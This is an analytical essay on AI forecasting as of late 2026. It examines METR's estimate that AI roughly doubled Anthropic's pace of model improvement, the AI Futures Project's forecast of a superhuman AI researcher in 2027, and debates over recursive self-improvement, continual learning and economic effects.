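In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. At 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, AI would take over coding between spring and autumn 2027 and become superintelligent between spring 2028 and spring 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. They had calculated that a pace of 65%, with this slowdown included, would put the whole transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

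Todd regards the scenario as one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, and on the numbers he is right. But events have tested only the run-up, in which companies build larger data centres and sell better agents. The scenario's most important claim is that AI will then speed up its own development enormously, and an accurate forecast of 2026 revenue is little evidence either way.

### What nobody can score

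Every forecast with a clear result concerned something measurable. Organisers need questions that will have an undisputed answer on a known date, so they choose benchmarks made up of checkable tasks, which are also the easiest to train AI on. Mathematics is the extreme case. A panel that asked about AI's judgement of which research is worth doing would have little to score, and AI did much worse on METR's few tests of that kind. Trend extrapolation's good record therefore covers the abilities it was most likely to predict well.

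Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks was also little help in identifying who was right about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.

LEAP asks about AGI, which it defines as AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039. The experts' forecasts for coding and mathematics had just turned out to be several years too late, and they answered the AGI question before the autumn's proofs.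 Their AGI dates are probably too late as well, but we can't infer by how much from their errors on benchmarks, because many of them may doubt that benchmarks measure what employers need.

Murphy and colleagues first reported that LEAP's experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and outcompeting any software engineer. But the institute had asked what share of panellists would choose that description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would not be rapid, but expected 23% of panellists to say it had been, would have given the same answer as one who thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. After titotal and others complained, the institute reworded the result.

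### Slow effects on the economy

Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and so far it has. He finds no large effects on GDP or employment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large." The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its recent range.

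This is compatible with revenue far above forecast. Even if American customers had paid the whole $100 billion, it would be about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy.

Forecasters who expected slow effects did so for different reasons. Patel used gap analysis. He thought AI would be less useful than its test scores suggested because it could not learn on the job. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panellist compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He was explaining why driverless taxis, which face different regulations in each city, would spread slowly. His argument would hold even if AI had no missing abilities. LEAP's experts expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued, but they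 were not asked how much of the difference was due to AI.

GDP would be the same whether AI could not do the work or nobody had adopted it yet, so it cannot be used to choose between these explanations. Software is a better test because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else and don't need a regulator's permission to publish an app. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

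Suppose coding activity did rise by 180%, to 2.8 times its old level, because AI made coding that much faster, and the rest of the work took as long as before. If coding had been a share s of the work behind each release, then

1 / ((1 − s) + s / 2.8) = 1.3

which gives s ≈ 0.36. On this simple account, nearly two-thirds of the work was something AI had not sped up, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and getting colleagues to agree. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for that, because these programmers were already using AI. The result gives gap analysis some support, at least for forecasts of when AI could replace a whole software team.

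Lack of demand may also have held releases back. Downloads did not rise to match the extra software, and a company has little reason to publish more apps if nobody wants them. Human review is another possible limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They proposed twice as many code changes, and the firm later reversed no larger a share of them than before. If AI's code was already that dependable, some of the review may have been unnecessary, and companies could release more software by cutting it, without any new AI ability.

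## November 2026: how much AI speeds up AI research

The untested part of *AI 2027* was its claim that AI would greatly speed up its own development. In autumn 2026, METR looked for that speed-up at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was now the main reason. Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive in 2027.

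### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equivalent to two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR was not paid, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

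Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says there that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore debate the benchmark scores but cannot check much of the explanation for them.

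Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Whether the figure reaches 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at roughly a doubling due to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

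### Measuring the pace

METR's published estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation compares the slope of the scores before October 2025 with the slope afterwards. A regression of this kind can be written as

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t)

where t is the number of years since October 2025, and is negative for earlier models. The yearly gain is b before that date and b + c after it. On the graph that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduces in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the gain rises from about 15 points a year to about 29, which makes the new pace 29/15, or 1.9, times the old one.

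The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the old rate was exactly 15 points, the new one could be anything from about 23 to 42. But the interval leaves out uncertainty about the method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, such as different ways of estimating how hard the benchmarks are, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. It judged the ratio to be about 2 overall, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

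Including models from every developer brought the ratio down to 1.4. In an index like this, each benchmark's difficulty is calculated from the scores of the models tested on it, so adding other companies' models can change the scale used to measure Anthropic's progress. One explanation METR offers is that AECI understated Anthropic's earlier progress. If the company had been gaining 21 points a year instead of 15, then 29 would be only 1.4 times as fast. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores distort the scale and 1.9 is the better figure. The published evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

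Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who saw only the public models could explain the scores by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The latest internal models make this harder to believe, and they raised an earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9. A mixture of a jump and a faster pace still fits quite well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with a one-off jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. A jump from training a bigger model is little evidence of next year's pace, so a forecaster who accepts the mixture should expect slower progress than one who extends the line at 29 points a year.

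All these figures are for well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR has warned that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025, but by October 2026 it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It called this guess very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons.

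The percentage applies to the extra speed, not the total. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

Lifland and colleagues derived the same figure from METR's report. It put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although three months earlier they had judged events to be behind it. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds of a SAR before 2029. Now all of them thought one would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

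They used several simple calculations and one version of their full model.

| Method | What it extends | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | How much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's data on how much of each research task AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing effect of each point of capability on research | July or December 2027 |
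| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in which AI improves AI software | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research-taste method assumes that progress stays at its new pace. It gives one date when each input is a single best estimate and another when the inputs are treated as uncertain. The uplift-per-point method instead assumes a particular kind of acceleration. For example, if one point on the index used to raise uplift by 2% and now raises it by 6%, the method projects that a point will later raise it by 10%. This method gives July if AI contributed nothing important a year ago and December if the staff's own reports are right.

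For the filtered model, the forecasters kept their existing model and its inputs but discarded every simulation in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, less than 4% of simulations had reached that speed. Half of the remaining simulations had a SAR by February 2027.

When the forecasters also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the amount above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. This is extremely fast, but growth was even faster in most of the simulations that passed the first filter.

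In the filtered model's median run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. METR's assessment gives some reason to doubt this, because METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life", early indications that this might soon change.

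An AI can speed researchers up a great deal by writing code and running experiments, even if the researchers still choose the direction, but a SAR has to choose the direction as well.

A forecaster who thought something had less than a 4% chance, and then reads a report that it has happened, should revise the model but also consider that the report may be wrong. Filtering does only the first of these. Suppose that METR's finding had an 80% chance of appearing if AI really was speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times, and a 10% chance of appearing if it was not. Starting from 4%, the probability that the speed-up is real becomes

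(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

If the chance of a false alarm was 2% instead of 10%, the answer is 63%. Lifland and colleagues had good reason to distrust their original 4%, because their models had changed so much during the year. They also published quickly and said there might be errors in the modelling. Still, the February date assumes METR is right, and a forecast also needs to give some weight to METR being wrong. The simple extrapolations depend less on how METR divided credit, since they mostly extend a recent pace or a trend in automation.

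### Who paid for the experiments

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but became less comfortable with them over the following two weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas before a large training run.

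His argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Doubling experimental compute alone makes software progress 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45). If software accounts for about two-thirds of all AI progress, the overall pace rises by 24%, the figure Tadepalli gives. He thinks an increase like this is very likely, because a company whose researchers have more ideas to test will want more computing power to test them.

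A follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), considers a company that expands experimental compute in proportion to AI's uplift. If both inputs grow by the same factor, the exponents imply that AI accounts for 55% of their combined effect and compute for 45%. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI itself would account for 55% of that, or 44% of the total. The table shows how much AI would be speeding up progress with each share, for several of METR's estimates of the overall pace.

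| Overall pace compared with the past | AI responsible for 80% | AI responsible for 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 1.88 |

The AI Futures Project's 1.7 is one of a wide range of estimates. The all-developer figure and Tadepalli's share put AI's contribution at 1.18, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year.

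Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its experimental compute grew, so the 44% follows from Tadepalli's assumption, not from a measurement. A company may not be able to expand experiments so freely, because training and paying customers also need the chips. Even on Tadepalli's account, AI made the extra experiments worth running. How credit is divided between AI and compute matters more for predicting future progress, because progress cannot keep accelerating on software alone if each gain in researchers' speed requires a matching increase in chips.

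Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, had already reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that progress had roughly doubled because AI provided more research labour, while computing power grew no faster than usual, so a shortage of experiments could not be a severe limit yet. His argument holds only if computing power for experiments stayed on trend, which Tadepalli disputes. METR's statement that it saw no bottlenecks ahead gives Davidson some support, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Davidson also thinks a shortage of computing power could still hold progress back later, and that an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating to superintelligence, is "far from inevitable."

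He also answers people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up. If progress has really become faster for some other reason, each unit of research effort must be producing more than expected, which should also bring forecasts forward. This reply works if the other reason is something like a better training method, but not if it is extra experimental compute, which is simply more effort.

### Seven times as fast, or 1.3?

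If AI is making overall progress much faster, it must be speeding up researchers even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how large the speedup for researchers must be. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Overall progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, she thinks the necessary uplift might be about tenfold after several months.

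This is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and in October 2026 they reported a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But her calculation assumes METR's conclusion that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, so the match shows that this conclusion and the staff's reports are compatible, not that either is true. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

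METR had reason for caution about such reports. In its survey of AI use earlier in the year, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR, 2026). In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic also warns in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

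Tadepalli had used an uplift of 7 in his explainer, which was enough for AI to speed up overall progress by about 1.6 times. He later worked out what else it implied. An uplift of 7 here means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything seven times as fast. In Greenblatt's formula, a company could get the same result by giving up AI or by keeping AI and losing enough computing power to cancel its benefit. If c is the share of experimental compute that remains, then

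7^0.55 × c^0.45 = 1

which gives c = 0.093. Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than lose AI.

If research speed rises only with the square root of headcount, as in the AI Futures Model, a company would need 49 times as many researchers to match a sevenfold speed-up from AI. Losing AI would therefore slow the company about as much as losing 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers who report huge uplifts would agree.

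OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. The same formula turns both answers into an uplift:

- Computing power: (1 / 0.7)^(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 1.34
- Headcount: √(1 / 0.6) ≈ 1.29

Both answers are about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that an uplift of this size speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. He expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

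The comparison is useful because people find it easier to exaggerate a multiple than to say they would sack 98% of their colleagues. But it doesn't measure the same thing as the Slack polls, since OpenAI's researchers compared current AI with GPT-5.2, already a capable coding model, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 made them 1.5 times as fast as they would be unaided, current AI makes them about twice as fast as unaided. The answers also come from a different company, with different internal models.

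A middle figure is more plausible than either extreme. Kwa had inferred an uplift of more than 2 from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff were merging in the spring. If, for illustration, the uplift was 2.5 and experimental compute grew to twice its usual level, software progress would be about 2.3 times as fast (2.5^0.55 × 2^0.45). If software accounts for two-thirds of the total, overall progress would be about 1.8 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. The calculation doesn't account for easy discoveries running out, which would lower the result, or for any improvement in AI since the spring, which would raise it. Still, METR's benchmark result can be roughly right even if nobody at Anthropic works seven times as fast.

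### An explanation from 2024

In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a cause that requires no help from AI: Anthropic may have expanded the same kind of reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change then, but began rising roughly twice as fast in late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with the first change, since the agents of 2024 were too weak. The best models are also not improving at four times the original rate, as they would be if each change had been a separate speed-up of the whole field.

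METR partly accepts this, since it thinks factors other than AI contributed to the change in late 2025, but it thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026. However, OpenAI's faster pace lasted well beyond its first year, so reinforcement learning could have sustained Anthropic's pace too. METR may have had good evidence against this, but readers cannot see it. The next year of scores should help distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic is only catching up on a known method, its line should stay fairly straight, whereas increasing help from AI should make it steeper.

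### Google DeepMind's return

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which he had dismissed as a serious competitor because he assumed that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. The research firm SemiAnalysis had also argued that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of computing power. But by November, two DeepMind models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, were doing very well on benchmarks.

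DeepMind has published results on how far AI automates its research, and Tadepalli thinks they look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If DeepMind caught up without an acceleration like Anthropic's, AI's help with research probably doesn't yet decide which company leads. This is a reasonable inference about public models, although he accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic probably still have better models in private. Following competitors is also easier than finding each advance first.

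Whether a SAR arrives by 2030 depends more on the measured pace of progress than on what caused it. Suppose a SAR was four years away in November 2026 at the old rate of progress. At a constant 1.9 times that rate, it would arrive around the end of 2028; at 1.4 times, in autumn 2029; and at 1.1 times, the lowest of METR's estimates, in mid-2030. The cause determines whether the pace will keep rising. The AI Futures Project's forecast that TED-AI will follow a SAR within months depends on that continued rise.

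## November 2026: whether automated research would close the gaps

Most 2025 forecasts of when AI would gain its missing abilities assumed that people would do the research. Patel's 50% chance of AI learning on the job by 2032 and Karpathy's estimate of a decade were both based on a sense of how fast human researchers make progress. In November 2026 Patel and several others argued that a missing ability delays AGI only until AI can do the research needed to add it. A social media user quoted by Mowshowitz expressed this idea by describing intelligence as partly "being able to patch the ways in which you are not intelligent."

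Automated research can bring a forecast forward by years. Suppose that in December 2026 continual learning is ten years of research away at the ordinary pace, which would put it in December 2036. If AI takes over the research at the end of 2028 and does it six times as fast, the remaining eight years of work take sixteen months, and AI has the ability in spring 2030. If continual learning is instead twenty years away, the date moves only to the end of 2031. But if AI does the research only twice as fast, the ten years of work are not finished until the end of 2032.

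### Patel's change of mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks automated research will then produce so much progress in a single year that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Early in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind over about three months of debating the question and watching AI's results in mathematics.

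His argument has four premises:

1. AI research is largely verifiable, because researchers can measure whether an idea makes a model better.
2. Current AI excels at verifiable work and is already doing a growing share of AI research.
3. Once AI does all the research, it will compress years of progress into one.
4. That progress will extend to the abilities AI lacks, including those that are hard to measure.

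Someone can accept the first three and reject the last. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly separates the claim that AI will soon speed up its own development from the claim that superintelligence will quickly follow.

For the second premise, Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, and two figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most each ran about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August.

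Both figures are rising extremely fast, but neither measures the quality of the work. By Kwa's model, handing over 26% of the work multiplies the time people have for the rest by only 1.35, before counting AI's help with the tasks people still lead. The dollar figure shows how much researchers use AI when their employer pays for it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thinks deep-learning research may speed up like an avalanche around 2027, gave a more direct measure. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), working without help, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46% in October. That is rapid improvement, but the best researchers in the world would not fail at more than half of such tasks.

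### Continual learning, solved or bypassed

Patel does not think anyone has solved continual learning. A reader named Jim, who uses AI at work every day, told him he saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel largely agrees with Jim in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion published on 24 November (Patel, 2026). He still holds that models lack basic abilities to learn, and he thinks they are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor, the job he used as an example in 2025.

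He has changed his view of where continual learning is needed. He now expects AI to become superb at AI research while it still does other jobs poorly. That research would produce as much progress in a year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting models would have the kind of general ability that people have. In his view, AI can do this research without continual learning at first, and the research then solves continual learning.

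AI research is itself a job that people learn by doing. A researcher who has watched forty training runs fail knows things that a newcomer with the same notes does not. If an AI video editor lacks this kind of experience, an AI researcher presumably lacks it too. Patel answers this objection by arguing that AI research has far more results that a computer can check, so a model can make up for inexperience by trying many things.

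The experiment by Qin and colleagues supports his view a little, since experience gave their agents a head start but hardly improved their final results. Experience may therefore matter less in this work than in Patel's studio, at least on short problems. METR's report on Anthropic supports it less, since AI still needed people for the most important parts of training.

### The comparison with mathematics

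In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 OpenAI's AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Two years before writing his essay, Patel had asked Dario Amodei why models that had read so much did not connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. Models now do this in mathematics, and Patel expects the same to happen in AI research.

Toby Ord, in an essay that Patel quotes, accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. He also thinks posing questions matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so inventing topology was worth more than settling any number of obscure conjectures. AI companies need training recipes that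 work, and most of the field's progress over the past fifteen years required little new theory. He therefore thinks working tirelessly through a long list of ideas would be far more valuable in AI research.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI must ask deep questions before it can be useful, but it leaves out the difficulty of checking ideas. A mathematician can use a proof checker to find out easily and with certainty whether a proof is right. Testing a training idea takes computing power, and a small test can be misleading because some changes that help small models don't help large ones.

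Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 ideas, of which two are good. Small experiments identify both, but they also give false positives for 5% of the others, which leaves 52 candidates. If confirming a candidate takes a hundred times as much computing power as a small experiment, the confirmations use the computing power of 5,200 small experiments, compared with 1,000 for the first round. An AI with better research taste would avoid most of that computation, but taste is fairly close to what Ord thinks AI lacks.

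Cindy Wu, another critic, argued that somebody also has to define the measure, because an AI that optimises a badly chosen one will learn to score well without gaining the ability it is meant to track. She thought most of the work of making AGI was turning vague goals into measures that are hard to game in this way.

In his replies, Patel proposes several measures that he thinks would track general progress whatever methods researchers use. One is a model's loss on text it has not seen, roughly how badly it predicts each next word. Others are how many open mathematical problems it solves, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

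Loss has been a useful guide to what models can do. According to figures from Pachocki reported by 虎嗅网, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, models became far more capable at mathematics and computer security, and at about 0.76 they began steadily producing new results on open problems. Pachocki thinks another sudden change may come between 0.68 and 0.70. But loss can keep falling even if the model still forgets everything between sessions, and GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 on storing new memories.

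The video-game measure has a different problem. Patel calls fast learning of new games one of the main ways people still differ from AI. GPT-6 Astra learned nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the median person, but it still can't edit his videos. A harder version using commercial games, which are much richer than ARC's, might be a better guide, but Astra's result is the sort of disappointment that Wu's objection predicts.

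Asawa and colleagues' score for how much an agent gains from experience is a closer measure of the missing ability. Automated researchers could test thousands of memory designs against a score like that, but the existing test is short. To find out whether an AI learns a job as well as a person does in six months, researchers would need six months or a very good simulation of the client, the coworkers and the mistakes.

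### The transformer and ideas nobody was measuring

Patel's main historical example is the invention of the transformer. Earlier language networks processed text in order and had to retain any information needed later. A mechanism called attention lets a network use any relevant part of the text directly. By 2017, when the transformer paper appeared, many researchers had already seen that attention could carry information across long sequences and let more of the training run in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, believes somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

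Patel thinks current AI is best at this sort of discovery, because it takes persistence and a knowledge of neighbouring fields. The example shows that the pieces of a valuable idea can be available for years before anyone combines them. But hindsight makes it easier to see which pieces belonged together. Researchers in 2015 had many other promising pieces, and most combinations of them would have produced nothing useful. A better test would give an AI only the research available in 2015 and a realistic amount of computing power, and see what it built.

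Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, gives an example that suggests the opposite. According to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill distinguishes research that optimises a stated goal from open-ended science, in which nobody can state the goal beforehand. While DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games, Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. He did not find this goal by improving a score that researchers already tracked, but once he had chosen it, optimising it was the kind of work that AI may soon do.

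Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes a similar distinction in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects AI to surpass every human engineer at running large clusters of chips within a few years. He also thinks AI could automate much of pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of data and network designs for the current kind of model. But he thinks all this "will not make our models dramatically different in nature."

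Lambert's reason is that the most measurable parts of the work concern efficiency, such as how fast a chip trains a model or how much each answer costs. Hardware limits these gains, and he expects companies to capture the easy ones within a few years. Cheaper models would spread through the economy and could run for longer on each problem, but they might still have no superhuman abilities of economic value outside mathematics and coding.

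Whether Lambert is right depends on which example continual learning resembles. Learned memory modules, models that write their own study notes and networks that adjust as they read all existed by 2026, so the solution may be a combination of known parts, as the transformer was. O'Neill worries that the best learning system a chip could run may be very different from a transformer trained by reinforcement learning. In that case, AI could become excellent at improving current methods and still fail to invent their successor. Based on the published results, I think the number of partial solutions makes a combination of known parts somewhat more likely, but none of them has yet turned months of vague feedback into skill.

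### Six years of progress in one

GPT-3 came out in 2020, so Patel is predicting about six years' progress in one. Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives an idea of what this requires. If software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve s times as fast, where

(2/3) × s + 1/3 = 6

This gives s = 8.5. If experimental compute also stays on trend, labour has to grow by a factor of 8.5^(1/0.55), or about 49. AI would have to help as much as making every researcher 49 times as fast at everything.

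Three researchers whom Patel interviewed in September found a tenfold increase in AI researchers' productivity within two years quite credible. Under the same formula, that would make overall progress only 2.7 times as fast. A company running hundreds of thousands of AI researchers might get well beyond tenfold, so Patel's figure isn't absurd. The formula may also be wrong this far outside the range where anyone has tested it. But the premise requires a much larger speed-up than even enthusiastic staff report today.

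One of the three was John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he describes a cycle in which a new model amazes people and then starts to feel stupid after about a month. Models can write far more code than a person, but this doesn't make researchers a hundred times as productive, because their poor judgement and weak self-checking slow the rest of the work. Schulman thinks the cycle might repeat more times than people expect.

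Ege Erdil, who has since joined Google DeepMind, also doubts the third premise. He disagrees with forecasters about a software-only singularity, in which a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data from the world. Better AI finds ways to use them more efficiently, which produces better AI, and the loop continues through many tenfold gains before it runs out. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the evidence is too weak to give this scenario more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

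His caution is reasonable. Computing power, data and research labour have grown together, so there is no clear case on record of labour growing enormously while the other two stayed fixed. The same lack of evidence makes it hard to justify a figure near zero, and Erdil doesn't offer one.

Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, thinks AI will more likely than not surpass every human expert before 2029. The two agreed that their probabilities were not very far apart. If each of Patel's four premises has an 85% chance of being true, given the ones before it, there is a 52% chance that all four are true. At 67% each, the chance is 20%. Fairly modest doubts about each premise can therefore change Kokotajlo's forecast into something like Erdil's.

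### Skills that need data from elsewhere

Tadepalli makes the clearest objection to the fourth premise, which is that METR's report concerns how far AI is speeding up AI research, so it is not evidence that a Superhuman AI Researcher would soon lead to AI with top expertise in everything. People with long timelines usually dispute this step. They think progress will depend on collecting data in other fields, where examples are scarce and good work is hard to recognise. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not studied it enough to take a side.

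Nursing managers, for instance, may need a year to find out whether more staff stay under a new rota. Research inside an AI company cannot shorten that year, but the company might need fewer such examples if its models learned more from each.

In reply to his critics, Patel argues that learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models became useful in many other fields. This is good evidence that methods spread, but weaker evidence that they bring every skill up to the same standard, because reasoning models have improved far more at mathematics than at the judgement tasks METR set them.

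Patel also thinks automated researchers can supply better data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared collections of training text published between 2019 and 2026 with network designs from the same years. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

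The study is a decent answer for pretraining, but training a model for particular jobs is different. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that hires specialists, such as people who arrange cross-border company buyouts, to build simulated assignments and decide what counts as success. AI can interview these specialists and help build the simulations, which should speed up the process. Lambert reports that many of the simulations companies buy are low quality and clearly fixable. But an automated machine-learning researcher doesn't have the specialists' knowledge and would still need to get it from somewhere.

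Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, imagines this going wrong if AI becomes extremely good at everything people can put into a benchmark or a training simulation but still does badly in the real world. If there is no superintelligence by 2036, he told Patel, this would be his default explanation, together with a failure to solve continual learning. He considers this scenario unlikely because models trained by reinforcement learning already do better on tasks outside their training.

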